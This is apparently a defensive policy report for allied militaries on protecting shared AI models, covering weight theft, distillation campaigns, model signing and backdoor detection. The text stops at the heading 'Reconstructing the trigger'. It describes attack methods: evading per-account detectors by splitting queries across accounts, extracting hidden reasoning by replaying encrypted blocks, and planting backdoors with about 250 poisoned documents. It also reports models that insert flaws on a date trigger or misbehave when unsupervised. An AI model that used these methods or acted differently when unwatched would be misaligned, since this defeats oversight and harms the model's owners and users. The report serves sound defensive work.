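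On 30 September 2026, an OpenAI team that looks for surveillance equipment found a recording device plugged into a television in an executive conference room. The FBI arrested an engineer on 9 October, and prosecutors charged the engineer with trying to intercept conversations. The engineer pleaded not guilty, Ifeng reported in November. The Korea Times' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026) reports that OpenAI has no indication that the employee improperly accessed or took weights, source code or customer data.

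Recordings from a hidden microphone could reveal who has access to a one-terabyte weights file and how the company protects it, even though the microphone cannot copy the file itself. RAND puts routine sweeps for devices at SL3, and a sweep worked in this case. OpenAI's response is also useful to anyone writing a procedure for insider threats. Khaleej Times reports that the company gradually reduced the employee's access to systems and offices, then suspended it, and coordinated the timing of the dismissal with the FBI to avoid disrupting the investigation.

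In the second incident, Cathedral, a security start-up looking for flaws to report, broke into Anthropic's business systems. Its staff tried for a few days and failed, but its AI agents then got in within 12 hours through another company's business software, as TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours* describes. The agents reached salary details, meeting transcripts and staff messages. Anthropic says they did not reach weights or source code, and that it cut off their access the same day.

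An earlier intrusion, in early 2023, had a similar result. A hacker read an internal OpenAI forum and took details of the company's designs, but did not get into the systems where it builds and stores its models, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that China could, too* (2024). In both intrusions the separation between office systems and weights seems to have held. That supports RAND's advice to keep weights on dedicated machines, but it does not show that the weights are safe from a state. RAND notes that most advanced intrusions go undiscovered for years, and national security experts told it that the vast majority of top-level state attacks they knew of never became public.

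### Limiting how fast data can leave

A large model's size helps its defenders because copying it takes time. Over a connection of 100 megabits a second, a thief would need about 22 hours to copy the one-terabyte file from the earlier example, so a theft begun on Friday night could finish before staff return on Monday. If B's equipment lets only one gigabyte a day leave the enclave, the same theft takes 1,000 days.

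The limit on outgoing data must be built into hardware, because an intruder who controls the software could switch off a software limit. A hardware limit works even if nobody notices the intruder, and it gives investigators months to find the problem. RAND introduces this limit at SL4. Anthropic said in May 2025 that it had begun restricting outgoing traffic around its weights, so at least one developer has found a version of the idea workable.

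RAND's experts disagreed strongly over this measure. Some thought it highly effective and barely noticeable to legitimate users, while others thought it ineffective and very disruptive. Much depends on the workload. A token of English text takes up about four bytes, so a limit of one gigabyte a day would allow around 250 million tokens. Ten thousand staff, roughly the number on Maven, could each receive 20,000 tokens a day without exceeding it. NATO's cyber work, however, exchanges more than 10 billion tokens a day with a single provider. If a tenth of those are answers, they come to about four gigabytes, and a limit high enough to allow them would also let an attacker extract the weights in 250 days.

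Thiergart and colleagues suggest sending out only the results that users need, without the model's intermediate reasoning, and moving the heaviest users' systems inside the enclave. Moving systems inside suits software agents that scan code, since they can run next to the model and report only the flaws they find.

A thief can shorten the 1,000 days by storing each weight in four bits instead of eight, which halves the file size and the copying time, usually with a modest loss of quality. Even at eight bits, if twelve nations hold the same file and an enemy has broken into all their systems, it can take a different twelfth from each and have the whole file in about 83 days. Allies would need to compare their records of unusual outgoing traffic, because each nation's records would show only a twelfth of the theft.

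Fine-tuning creates a bigger problem. B may have stored what the model learned from its operation orders in an add-on of about ten gigabytes, which a thief could copy out in ten days. If anybody can download the base model, the thief then has B's complete planning model. B should base its limit on the size of the smallest file worth stealing. If that limit is too low for normal work, B should keep the add-on on a separate machine with a tighter limit.

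None of this stops someone from walking out with a drive, so B also has to block unused ports, search people as they leave and account for every backup.

### Fewer copies, and the weakest holder

If twelve holders each face an independent 2% yearly risk of theft, the chance of at least one theft in a year is 1 − 0.98¹², or about 21.5%. Over five years, it rises to about 70%.

If the alliance halved the risk at all twelve sites, its overall yearly risk of theft would fall to 11.4%. If it instead kept only four copies and let the other eight nations connect to them, the overall risk would fall to 7.8%, even with no improvement at the remaining sites. The four hosts would be busier and attract more attacks, but the risk at each would have to almost triple, to about 5.9%, before the overall risk returned to its current level.

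A shared model is only as secure as its least secure holder, because attackers look for the easiest copy to steal. A standard should state this as a rule and apply it to backups, test machines and the developer's own data centres as well as the main hosts. A nation that cannot meet the required level could still use the model through another nation's computers.

Some governments will object that a host could cut them off during a crisis, or that a missile could destroy the host's data centre. These risks are a good reason to have more than one host, but a weaker reason for every nation to run its own copy. Allies could spread three or four hosts across different regions and guarantee access by treaty. A nation that still wanted a reserve could store an encrypted copy that opens only with keys from two governments. An enemy who stole the copy would need both keys, but the nation would also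 depend on its partner to open it.

### Copying a model through its answers

Keeping fewer copies and limiting data do little against model extraction, in which the attacker trains a second model on the first model's answers. Developers do this with their own models to make cheaper versions for customers, as Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) explains. The answers take up far less space than the weights. For example, 150,000 answers averaging 1,000 tokens each fit into 0.6 gigabytes, less than one day's allowance under B's limit.

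Attackers particularly want a model's reasoning, the intermediate steps that developers often hide from users. To test how much those steps help, OpenAI trained two versions of the same student model on another model's programming and security work, one with the exact reasoning and the other with the summaries that ordinary users see. OKDIARIO's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026) reports that the version trained on the exact reasoning usually did better after initial training. After further training, it did better only with the most computing power tested, and the version trained on summaries did better with less. OpenAI still concludes that hiding the reasoning can limit the transfer of hacking skills. These results suggest that hiding it would slow some copying but not prevent it.

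US developers reported several large campaigns in 2026. In February Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using fraudulent accounts to copy its Claude models. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Says Chinese AI Firms Used 16 Million Claude Queries* (2026) attributes over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek. In September OpenAI described a July attempt to extract hidden reasoning, and Anthropic reported another Moonshot operation. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* covers both. The last column below shows requests per account.

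| Campaign | Accounts | Requests | Requests per account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies, reported by Anthropic in February | About 24,000 | Over 16 million | About 670 |
| OpenAI's busiest two days, 24 and 25 July | Over 4,000 | 16,000 | About 4 |
| Moonshot over ten days, reported by Anthropic in September | 5,380 | Almost 300,000 | About 56 |

OpenAI's software sends the user's computer an encrypted block of reasoning, which the computer returns with the next request. In the July campaign, the attackers pasted blocks from one conversation into another and asked the model to write them out, so they did not have to break the encryption. OpenAI has since closed that route. OKDIARIO reports that in OpenAI's own test of automated attacks, the success rate for recovering reasoning from an earlier request fell from 54% against GPT-6 Astra to 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra. But according to Tom's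 Hardware, OpenAI has yet to add the same protections to versions that partners host. An ally that runs a supplier's model on its own computers should ask which protections come with it.

Who was responsible and how much they gained are less certain. OpenAI linked a core group of the accounts to people associated with Moonshot, but Johnson's *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026) notes that the company offered no hard evidence. Moonshot had denied in July that its Kimi K3 model came from distillation. The NSA, CISA and FBI make stronger claims in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), which names six companies and calls distillation the core of their AI development. Independent experts disagree about that, according to The Daily Upside's *OpenAI Models Going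 Rogue Fuels Debate on Cybersecurity*. Anthropic's head of threat intelligence told Fox News, in *Top AI firm alleges Chinese labs used 24K fake accounts*, that the gains were "substantial" but that the company could not measure them precisely.

These campaigns all targeted services open to the public, where fraudulent accounts cost little. The February campaign alone used more than twice as many accounts as Maven has users. On a military network, each account normally belongs to an identified person, so an enemy would more likely control a few staff accounts or one busy software agent. That may be enough to learn how B's planners work, since copying a narrow skill takes far fewer answers than copying a general model.

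### Detecting an attack spread over many accounts

Many detection systems assess each account separately. In *AI Model Extraction Attacks*, Schwarzer, Loevenich and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when an attacker divides the work among several accounts. The team, which includes researchers from the defence company Thales, presented the paper at a military communications conference. They tested PRADA, a defence that measures the spacing between an account's successive queries and raises an alarm if the pattern looks unnatural. PRADA needs at least 50 queries from an account before it can assess the pattern.

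The simulated attacker had 2,500 queries. In the table, precision is the share of alarms that were correct, and recall is the share of attack queries that the defence caught.

| Test | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| One account sends every query | 100% | 46.2% |
| 400 accounts take turns | No correct alarms | 0% |
| 400 accounts, with the defence pooling all queries | 100% | 83.1% |
| The same, with 99% ordinary queries mixed in | 1.0% | 99.3% |

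In the second test, each account sent only six or seven queries, too few for PRADA to start its analysis. Pooling the accounts' queries made the attack detectable again. The attackers who targeted OpenAI also spread their requests thinly, averaging about four per account on their busiest days.

The last result is worse than the high recall suggests. Only 1% of the alarms were correct, and because attack queries made up 1% of the traffic, a defence that raised an alarm for every query would have had the same precision. However, to hide 2,500 attack queries among 99% ordinary traffic, the attacker had to send about 250,000 queries in total, or 625 per account.

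Schwarzer and colleagues argue that NATO must expect coordinated attackers of this kind. They recommend assessing what queries would reveal in combination, whoever sends them, but did not test such a defence. Their target was a small program that recognises handwritten digits. Generative models give much richer answers and receive far more varied questions, so the percentages will not apply to them. The weakness of judging each account alone should still apply, because it comes from the 50-query minimum rather than the type of model.

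### Which defences allies could share

The US agencies want companies to compare activity across providers, and they call for information-sharing with allied nations. The easiest thing to share is a description of suspicious traffic. One nation can tell its allies what extraction requests look like, and each ally can search its own logs without sending its staff's prompts abroad. The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities* reports that OpenAI found a cluster of more than 15,000 users in July by following related patterns in their prompts. This kind of search works however thinly attackers spread their requests, but only for patterns that someone has already noticed.

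Pooling the query records could reveal new patterns, as in the third test above, but C's questions reveal C's plans. Exchanging numbers computed from each question instead of its text protects less than it seems to, because an analyst with the same software could guess a question about a particular bridge, compute its numbers and look for a match. Where several nations use one host, it is better for a detection team there to search the questions. The host's computers already process them all, so they need not be sent anywhere else, and A needs to receive only confirmed alerts. Nations that run separate hosts would give away much more by pooling records, and should start with shared descriptions.

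Staff may also object on privacy grounds, since pooled logs would show foreign analysts what each officer asked and when. Military networks commonly log users' activity already, but usually for their own security teams. A standard could replace names with codes that only the officer's own country can reverse, set a date for deleting the logs and forbid using them to judge anyone's performance.

Common rate limits raise fewer objections, because allies can agree on a number without showing each other their users' questions. They are also more useful on a closed network than on a public service. With a limit of 200 questions a day, an enemy who controls ten accounts would need about 22 years to collect 16 million answers. Collecting 150,000 would take only 75 days, so the limit protects the model's general abilities better than a narrow skill. Software agents need higher limits, and a headquarters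 in a crisis may need them lifted for a while. Each nation should also have a total limit, because an enemy with many accounts could collect many answers while keeping each account below its own limit.

Allies should not copy the US agencies' recommendation that companies subtly alter their answers to suspected attackers to make the answers less useful for training. A false alarm could then lead a planning system to give an officer a slightly wrong bridge limit, which is more serious than spoiling a user's homework or code on a commercial service. In the last of the four tests, 99 of every 100 alarms were false. A military system should instead refuse the request openly or ask the user to confirm their identity.

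Fingerprints show where a stolen copy came from. Before delivery, A trains each holder's copy to give an odd, prearranged answer to a few secret questions. If a suspicious model turns up, A can ask it those questions and identify the holder that lost it from the answers. Mistral's chief executive said that the model leaked in 2024 carried a mark of this kind. The technique works best when a thief publishes the model or sells access to it. It does little against an intelligence service that runs its copy in private, and further training may erase the mark.

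Holders may not welcome fingerprints, since a match would show whose security failed. Each fingerprint is also a hidden answer to a secret question, which makes it a backdoor. It is harmless, but an ally testing the model could not tell it from one planted by an enemy. A could deposit the secret questions with a body that all the allies trust, such as NCIA, which could then confirm that a suspicious behaviour was the agreed mark. Fingerprinting would also give each holder a slightly different file, so twelve allies could no longer check their copies against one published hash, and A would have to sign each version.

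## Checking that a delivered model is the one that was approved

Every holder needs a way to check that its copy of a model is identical to the one A released. Software companies have long used hashes and digital signatures for such checks, and the same methods work for models. In the three-nation case, the procedure has six steps.

| Step | Who does what | What it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Hash | A computes a fingerprint of every file | Changes too small to notice |
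| 2. Sign | A signs the list of fingerprints | An enemy who replaces the files and the list together |
| 3. Record origin | A lists the data, software and earlier models it used | Untraceable ingredients |
| 4. Verify on receipt | B checks the signature and recomputes the fingerprints | Changes in transit |
| 5. Register | B tests the version and enters it in a register of approved models | Genuine versions that are untested or withdrawn |
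| 6. Verify at loading | B's server repeats the check at every start | Changes in storage |

### Hashes and signatures

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length. The same file always gives the same string, and if the function is sound, nobody knows a practical way to find two different files that give the same string. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters.

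A toy model could have a single weight, stored in one byte. If the weight is 0, the SHA-256 hash of the file starts with 6e340b9c. If the weight is 1, the hash starts with 4bf5122f, although the two files differ by a single bit. In a one-terabyte file, changing one weight in a trillion likewise flips about half the bits of the hash. The hash does not show which weight changed or whether the change matters, so it cannot distinguish a disk error from a backdoor.

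Hashing a one-terabyte model takes about 17 minutes at one gigabyte a second. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, recommends a separate hash for each file and, for extremely large models, for portions of files. Several processors can then share the work, and a mismatch shows roughly where the change is.

A hash does not help if an enemy can replace both the model and the published hash. A digital signature solves this with a pair of mathematically linked keys. A signs the list with a private key, which it keeps secret, and anyone with the public key can check the signature. If an enemy changes even one character of the signed list, the check fails. B has to get A's public key by a route the enemy does not control, such as an officer carrying it by hand. Otherwise, the enemy could send B a false key along with a false model.

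### The OpenSSF specification

A model arrives as many files, including the weights, the settings and the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens. If A signed each file separately, an enemy could combine genuine files from different versions into a model that A never released. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a format that avoids this, from an industry body called the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF). A lists every file with its hash, signs the whole list and puts the result in a separate signature file, so the method works with any model format.

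To verify the model, B's software checks the signature, recomputes the hashes and compares them with the list. B should also reject any file that is not on the list. The reference tool, described in Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), skips files related to the version-control program Git by default, so B would have to delete those or check them separately.

Since March 2025, the chip maker NVIDIA has used this method to sign all the models it publishes in its own catalogue, according to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. OpenSSF has also worked with Google's model-sharing site Kaggle on a prototype that signs models automatically as their authors upload them. The October 2025 release of the reference tool is still labelled "alpha", meaning an early version. Allies could therefore adopt the format now, but should test the tool thoroughly before a classified system depends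 on it.

NVIDIA signs models just before publication. The Coalition for Secure AI also wants a signature at the end of training, because an insider could alter the model between training and publication. A military standard should require both signatures. It should also require B to verify the model immediately before loading it, since months may pass between approval and use. Signing and verification don't cover what happens to the model once it is in the server's memory. Checking that requires evidence from the hardware.

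### How C checks a model that B has changed

When B fine-tunes the model, it has to sign the new version itself. B's signed record should include the root hash of A's version, a single hash computed from A's whole list. C can then check that both signatures are valid and that the root hash in B's record matches A's list.

C has no copy of the weights, so it cannot recompute their hashes. It can check the paperwork from its own headquarters, but it needs an inspector at B's data centre or evidence from B's hardware to learn whether B's server holds the files on the list.

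How much C can confirm also depends on how B fine-tuned the model. If B put its changes in a ten-gigabyte add-on, A's terabyte of weights still matches A's hashes, so C has to trust B only for the add-on. If B changed all the weights, none of the weights files will match, and C has to trust B's claim that it started from A's model. Add-ons are therefore better for integrity, although they are also easier to steal.

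### Bills of materials

Allies can choose between two established formats for the AI bill of materials (AIBOM). SPDX began as a format for listing software packages and their licences. Version 3.0, published in 2024, added profiles for AI models and datasets, with fields for training information, test results and known limitations. CycloneDX, from the security foundation OWASP, has covered machine learning since version 1.5 in 2023. Its model card summarises a model's design, datasets, performance and limits, and the format can also record the earlier models from which a new one was derived.

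Either format would work, but a contract should name the exact version. The Coalition for Secure AI points out that SPDX is an international standard, ISO/IEC 5962:2021. That edition predates the AI profile, so a contract citing only the ISO number would not require any of the AI fields.

The compulsory fields should cover at least the base model and its root hash, each dataset and its hash, the training software, and any limits on who may see the model. SPDX has a confidentiality field for datasets, but its permitted values are traffic-light colours, which do not match NATO's classification grades, so allies would need to add their own field. B could list its operation orders under a code name and give the full title only to nations entitled to know it. If a report in that collection later turns out to be false, those nations can find every model trained on it.

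A should include the AIBOM in the signed list of files. Otherwise an enemy could leave the model unchanged and replace the document that describes it.

### A register of approved versions

A signature stays valid after someone finds a flaw in the model. An enemy who cannot forge A's signature might reinstall last year's genuine version, which has a weakness the enemy knows how to use. To prevent this, B's server has to check the model against a register as well as verify its signature. Each entry has to list the model's root hash, signers, test results, permitted uses and current status, and the register also has to be signed.

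The register also detects silent updates by suppliers, as long as B holds the files. If A replaces a file without notice, the new file's hash will not be in the register, so the server will not load the file. A model's behaviour also depends on its standing instructions, its filters and the server software, so the register should cover those too.

NATO cannot check OpenAI's cyber models this way, because it buys them as a service and has no file to hash. The contract would have to specify a named version and require OpenAI to give notice before any change and keep the old version running while NATO tests the new one. NATO could also send the same few hundred questions every day and look for shifts in the answers. That would probably reveal a new model, but a small change aimed at one subject could easily go undetected.

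### Why opening a model file can be dangerous

Many Python programs save models in a format called pickle. A pickle file is a series of instructions for rebuilding an object, and some of them make Python call a named function. These calls normally reconstruct the arrays of weights, but an attacker can create a file that names a function that runs commands on the computer. Python will run that function while loading the file, before anyone uses the model.

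Safetensors, a format from the model-sharing company Hugging Face, contains no such instructions. The file starts with a list of each array's name, number type and position, and the rest is numbers. According to NVIDIA's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance*, Hugging Face has offered the format to the foundation behind PyTorch, the most common software for training models.

Hashing a file only reads its bytes, so B can safely check a pickle file's signature before opening it. But if an enemy had already broken into A's computers, A might have signed a hostile file. B should therefore refuse all pickle files, even signed ones. The Coalition for Secure AI gives this rule as an example of a policy that a buyer might set. Safetensors protects only the weights file. Some models also come with their own Python programs, and the Australian Cyber Security Centre warns that attackers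 can put hostile code in installation scripts and in software that prepares the data. B has to review all this code as it would any other software.

The Centre and its partners also suggest compressing or pruning a model to disrupt malware hidden in the weights. This changes the files, so A's signature no longer matches them. B would have to verify A's version before making the change, then test the result and sign it as its own. For a Safetensors file the benefit is modest, because hidden malware cannot start unless another program extracts and runs it. Controlling which programs run on the server addresses that risk more directly.

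### Closed networks and signing keys

The OpenSSF tool's default method relies on Sigstore, a free service for signing software. The signer logs in with a Google, GitHub or Microsoft account and receives a short-lived certificate, and Sigstore records the event in a public log whose entries cannot be deleted. A company that monitors the log can spot signatures in its name that it did not make.

Classified networks cannot reach those services, and a public entry for B's planning model would reveal that the model exists. The tool also accepts ordinary certificates and self-hosted Sigstore installations. Ordinary certificates are simpler, but without a log A might never learn that someone had stolen its key. For shared models, allies should keep a log on their own classified network, with a copy in each nation so that no single administrator can rewrite it unnoticed. The entries would contain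 hashes and signers' names but no weights.

Each nation should keep its own private key in a device that can sign models without releasing the key, and two officers should have to approve each signature. A single NATO key would be easier to manage, but whoever stole it could sign models for all 32 members. NATO could instead maintain a signed list of national public keys and the models each is valid for. If one nation fine-tuned another's base model, its key would be valid for the fine-tuned version but not for the base model.

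### Withdrawing a model from a disconnected unit

The OpenSSF specification leaves key management to its users, so allies would have to write their own rules for cancelling keys and withdrawing models. A ship that has lost its connection cannot look up whether a model has been withdrawn, but even a slow radio link can carry the list of withdrawn versions. A SHA-384 hash takes 48 bytes, so a list of a thousand takes 48 kilobytes. Each list should have a number and a date so that the crew can tell if they have missed one. An enemy who jams the link could still keep a withdrawn model in service, but only until its approval lapses.

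Cancelling a stolen key is harder. Models that A signed before the theft are still sound, but the thief can sign a hostile model and give it an earlier date. With a shared log, B can reject any signature that wasn't logged before the theft. Without one, A has to re-sign every model with a new key, and every ally has to stop accepting the old signatures. A ship at sea might then have no valid model, and that risk alone justifies keeping a log.

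### Signatures that outlast quantum computers

Most signatures in use today depend on mathematical problems that a large quantum computer could solve. Anyone who had one could calculate A's private key from A's public key and sign anything in A's name. No such machine exists yet, but military equipment stays in service for decades, and a verification key built into hardware may be impossible to replace.

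For US national security systems, the NSA approves the algorithms ML-DSA-87 for any signature, LMS and XMSS for signing software and firmware, and SHA-384 or SHA-512 for hashing. New acquisitions must use quantum-resistant algorithms from 1 January 2027 (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*). According to an NSA presentation (Stern, 2026), all these systems should be quantum-resistant by 2031.

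The October 2025 version of the OpenSSF tool falls short of that list. When the private key is in a hardware device, as a military would want, the tool supports only elliptic-curve keys, which a quantum computer could break. Trail of Bits' *Building cryptographic agility into Sigstore* (2026) describes working versions of LMS and ML-DSA written for the wider Sigstore project, so the gap can probably be closed, but OpenSSF's *Post Quantum Cryptography in Sigstore* (2026) notes that each Sigstore component still needs a plan. Allies' timetables also differ. Biometric Update's *Anthropic’s findings leave digital identity’s post-quantum transition on track* reports that the United Kingdom advises moving high-priority systems by 2031 and the rest by 2035. A British host's software might therefore be unable to check a new American signature.

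An ML-DSA-87 signature takes 4,627 bytes, about 65 times as much as a common elliptic-curve signature but negligible beside a terabyte-sized model. With LMS and XMSS, each signature uses up a one-time key, and Encryption Consulting warns that using the same key twice breaks the scheme's security. Restoring a signing device from an old backup could cause a key to be reused. It is also unclear whether a file of weights counts as software under the NSA's rules. ML-DSA avoids both problems and is the better main choice for a coalition that signs at several sites.

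Even a well-studied algorithm can fail. HAWK was a candidate for a new US signature standard and had survived two years of expert review. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported that an AI model, working with one researcher, had found an attack in about 60 hours at a cost of roughly $100,000. The attack cut the expected work of recovering a key for the smallest version of HAWK from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. According to Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026), HAWK's designers withdrew it because the larger keys needed to restore its security would have made it too inefficient to compete. A person reached similar results later the same week.

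Nobody had deployed HAWK, so its withdrawal caused little disruption. If allies had built it into their model registers and ships' computers, they would have had to replace it everywhere at once. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published a quantum attack on the type of mathematics ML-DSA relies on. The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by independent cryptographers, found that the attack needs vastly more computation than earlier ones, which are already far beyond practical reach. The cryptographers expect the attack to improve, however, and recommend choosing the highest security level, combining schemes with different mathematical foundations, and designing systems so that each scheme can be replaced quickly. NIST (2026) remains confident in its standards.

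An allied standard could follow that advice with little extra work by requiring two signatures on every list of files, one with ML-DSA-87 and one with LMS, which relies only on a hash function. An enemy would have to break both to forge a list. If one algorithm failed, the other would protect the models while allies re-signed the lists, without having to redeliver the weights.

Being able to change algorithms also creates a risk. Some web software used to read the name of the signature algorithm from the message it was checking. Attackers wrote "none" there, and the software accepted messages with no real signature. Trail of Bits and the Sigstore developers therefore take the choice of algorithm from the verifier's own settings and allow only fixed combinations of signature and hash algorithms. NATO would have to send those settings to every unit along with the list of withdrawn models, or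 a disconnected ship would keep accepting an algorithm that everyone else had abandoned.

### What a valid signature cannot show

A valid signature shows who approved a model file and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the model was sound when it was signed. In 2020 the US company SolarWinds sent customers a correctly signed update that contained Russian intruders' code, because the intruders had altered the software before the company signed it. A model can likewise contain a backdoor before anyone signs it, and *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) recommends checking a model's origin as only one of several layers of defence.

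Reproducible builds provide a stronger check. The developer releases the inputs and instructions, the buyer builds the product independently, and matching hashes show that nothing else went in. This works well for server software. For a large model, repeating the training could cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and the hashes would probably still differ, because chips round their results and thousands of them working in parallel do not always add numbers in the same order. With rounding to three significant digits, adding 4 to 1,000 twice gives 1,000, but adding the two 4s together first gives 1,010.

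The method is more practical for checking B's changes to the model. If B compresses A's weights from eight bits to four with a fixed procedure, C's inspector can run the same procedure on A's signed file and expect an identical hash. Repeating B's fine-tuning is also feasible, but the inspector would need to see B's operation orders, and B would have to hold the software, hardware and order of calculations constant. Even with a perfect match, the inspector could not tell whether the data was poisoned, since both runs would use the same data.

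Signed training records are an alternative that needs fewer resources. A states which data and procedure produced the model, and signs hashes of the datasets and of copies of the model saved during training. A can keep the data secret, and an auditor can later check it against the hashes to confirm that A has not substituted a cleaner version. The record depends on A's honesty, and an intruder in A's training system could falsify it before A signs. It is most useful after something has gone wrong, when investigators need to know which models used a poisoned source and which saved copy predates the poisoning.

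## Testing a model for poisoning and hidden backdoors

A signature cannot reveal a backdoor that was already in the model when one ally signed it, so the ally receiving the model has to look for one in the weights or in the model's answers. Researchers can find backdoors fairly well in small models with simple triggers, but nobody can yet find them reliably in a large language model.

### Why ordinary tests miss a backdoor

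During training, a model learns any pattern that improves its predictions. If a few hundred documents always follow a rare phrase with a certain kind of text, the model learns that pairing too. This barely affects the rest of its behaviour, because the phrase hardly ever occurs elsewhere in the data. Someone with access to the finished weights, such as an insider, can also edit them directly to add a backdoor, without needing a large body of poisoned data. Reese and colleagues, in the final report of the US research programme TrojAI, describe one such attack that used only 15 pairs of examples and left performance on normal inputs almost unchanged.

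Acceptance tests usually measure how often a model is right on typical questions. Suppose B asks its planning model 3,000 questions and every answer is sound. If the true failure rate were p, the chance of seeing no failures would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰, which is about 5% when p is 0.1%. B can therefore be 95% confident that the model fails on fewer than about one in 1,000 questions of the kind B asked.

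Testing a model on randomly chosen requests can easily miss a backdoor that appears only when a request names one particular river. If one request in 10,000 names the river, a random set of 3,000 has only a 26% chance of including at least one that does. Yet if 10,000 staff each send 20 requests a day, they will set off the backdoor about 20 times daily.

A trigger can be a date or a situation as well as a name or odd phrase. In one experiment that Reese and colleagues describe, a model wrote sound code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour, and training on hostile inputs sometimes taught the model to recognise its trigger better. In another experiment, a software agent misbehaved only when it judged that no human was supervising it. B should therefore test under realistic conditions,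 with the standing instructions and document store that staff will use, and repeat some tests with the system's date set months or years ahead.

### How few poisoned documents it takes

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tests whether larger models are harder to poison. Researchers used to measure poisoning as a percentage of the training data, which suggested that larger models were safer because an attacker would have to plant far more text. The team, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. They gave larger models more data and mixed in 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents.

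The planted behaviour was a harmless one in which the model produced gibberish after a trigger phrase, and the researchers could measure it without further training. One hundred poisoned documents were too few, but 250 worked at every model size. For the largest models, those 250 documents made up 420,000 of the 260 billion training tokens, or 0.00016%. Controlling 0.1% of the data, a share used in earlier research, would have required about 155,000 documents of the same length.

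The same team's fine-tuning experiments are closer to B's situation. The team trained a Meta model with eight billion weights to obey harmful requests when they contained a trigger and refuse them otherwise. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, and raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference. An insider who can slip enough false orders into B's archive may therefore succeed however large the archive is. The model also behaved normally when a prompt contained a similar but incorrect trigger, so a tester who nearly guessed the trigger would probably see nothing unusual.

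A standard should not use the figure of 250 as a threshold. A model with one trillion weights is more than 75 times larger than any in the study, and a backdoor that subtly changes a plan may take more examples than one that produces gibberish. Souly and colleagues did not test whether backdoors planted during the main training stage survive the later training that makes a model helpful and safe. In a separate experiment, further training on clean data slowly weakened a backdoor that switched the model's language.

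### Why screening the data is not enough

B can screen its fine-tuning data, but data that passes safety screening can still make a model misbehave, as Balcells Obeso and colleagues at Anthropic showed in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (2026).

Testers can also train a small trial model on a suspicious batch and watch what it does. But a batch that seems harmless in this test may still be dangerous. In the experiments in *Homeopathic Learning* (2026), poisoned examples could have little or no effect on their own, yet create a backdoor once the researchers added clean examples of the same kind. Adding more clean examples made the backdoor stronger. For a dataset of fixed size, the effect peaked at intermediate shares of poison and nearly disappeared when all the data was poisoned. The researchers suggest that a model trained only on poisoned examples links the behaviour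 to the task in general, and that clean examples teach it to link the behaviour to the trigger.

If C contributes a batch of reports, B should therefore test a trial model on the full mixture as well as on C's batch. Adding more clean data is not a safe remedy, because unrelated data weakened the effect in these experiments but did not remove it.

Automatic filters may also miss backdoors. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, report that filtering can stop a model learning some dangerous technical subjects, but works less well on simpler tendencies such as toxicity. A backdoor is a tendency, and it may not involve any forbidden subject. Casper and colleagues also point out that models anyone can download often pass through several developers in different countries, any of whom could add a backdoor. Fewer developers handle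 a coalition model, but the same risk arises each time a nation modifies it.

### How TrojAI tested its detectors

TrojAI is the largest public source of evidence on detecting backdoors. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, started the programme in 2020, and its final report is dated 23 January 2026. IARPA assumed that a buyer has a finished model but cannot see how the supplier trained it, which is B's position.

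According to Reese and colleagues, the testers built 19,264 models, about half of them with backdoors. The models' tasks ranged from classifying street signs to spotting malicious software. Outside research teams wrote detectors, programs that examine a model and estimate the probability that it has a backdoor.

In each round the testers released one set of models for teams to practise on and kept a second set secret for scoring. Teams sent their detectors to NIST, which ran them on isolated virtual machines without a network connection. Teams could submit a new version roughly every 12 hours, so a persistent team could learn about the secret set from its own scores. To check for this, NIST kept a third, holdout set in most rounds.

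The main score was the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen backdoored model a higher probability of having a backdoor than a randomly chosen clean one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.0.

### Analysing the weights

Some detectors examine a model's weights without running the model. They compute statistics for each layer, such as the weights' average, extremes and overall size, and look for patterns that separate backdoored models from clean ones.

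The simplest check of a model's weights works on classifiers, which sort inputs into categories. A classifier's last layer has one row of weights for each category. A backdoor must put any input containing the trigger into the attacker's chosen category, so that category's row tends to have unusually large positive weights. In a model with ten categories, nine rows might each add up to around 50 and the tenth to 80, which a standard outlier test would flag. This check is unlikely to work on a language model, which chooses among tens of thousands of tokens and whose backdoor may affect many of them.

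More general versions learn to tell clean models from backdoored ones by training on examples of both, which must be similar to the model under test. They become less accurate as models grow, because a backdoor in a large network can be spread over many tiny changes. They are fast, though, and in some rounds one team's detector checked all the models in about ten minutes.

TrojAI's testers found detection much easier when every model started from the same known original, because a detector could then look only at what had changed. In a coalition, A's signed model can serve as that original for B and C. An inspector can subtract A's weights from B's and examine the difference. If B fine-tuned with an add-on, the add-on file is already the difference. The comparison would not show a backdoor in A's original.

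### Reconstructing the trigger

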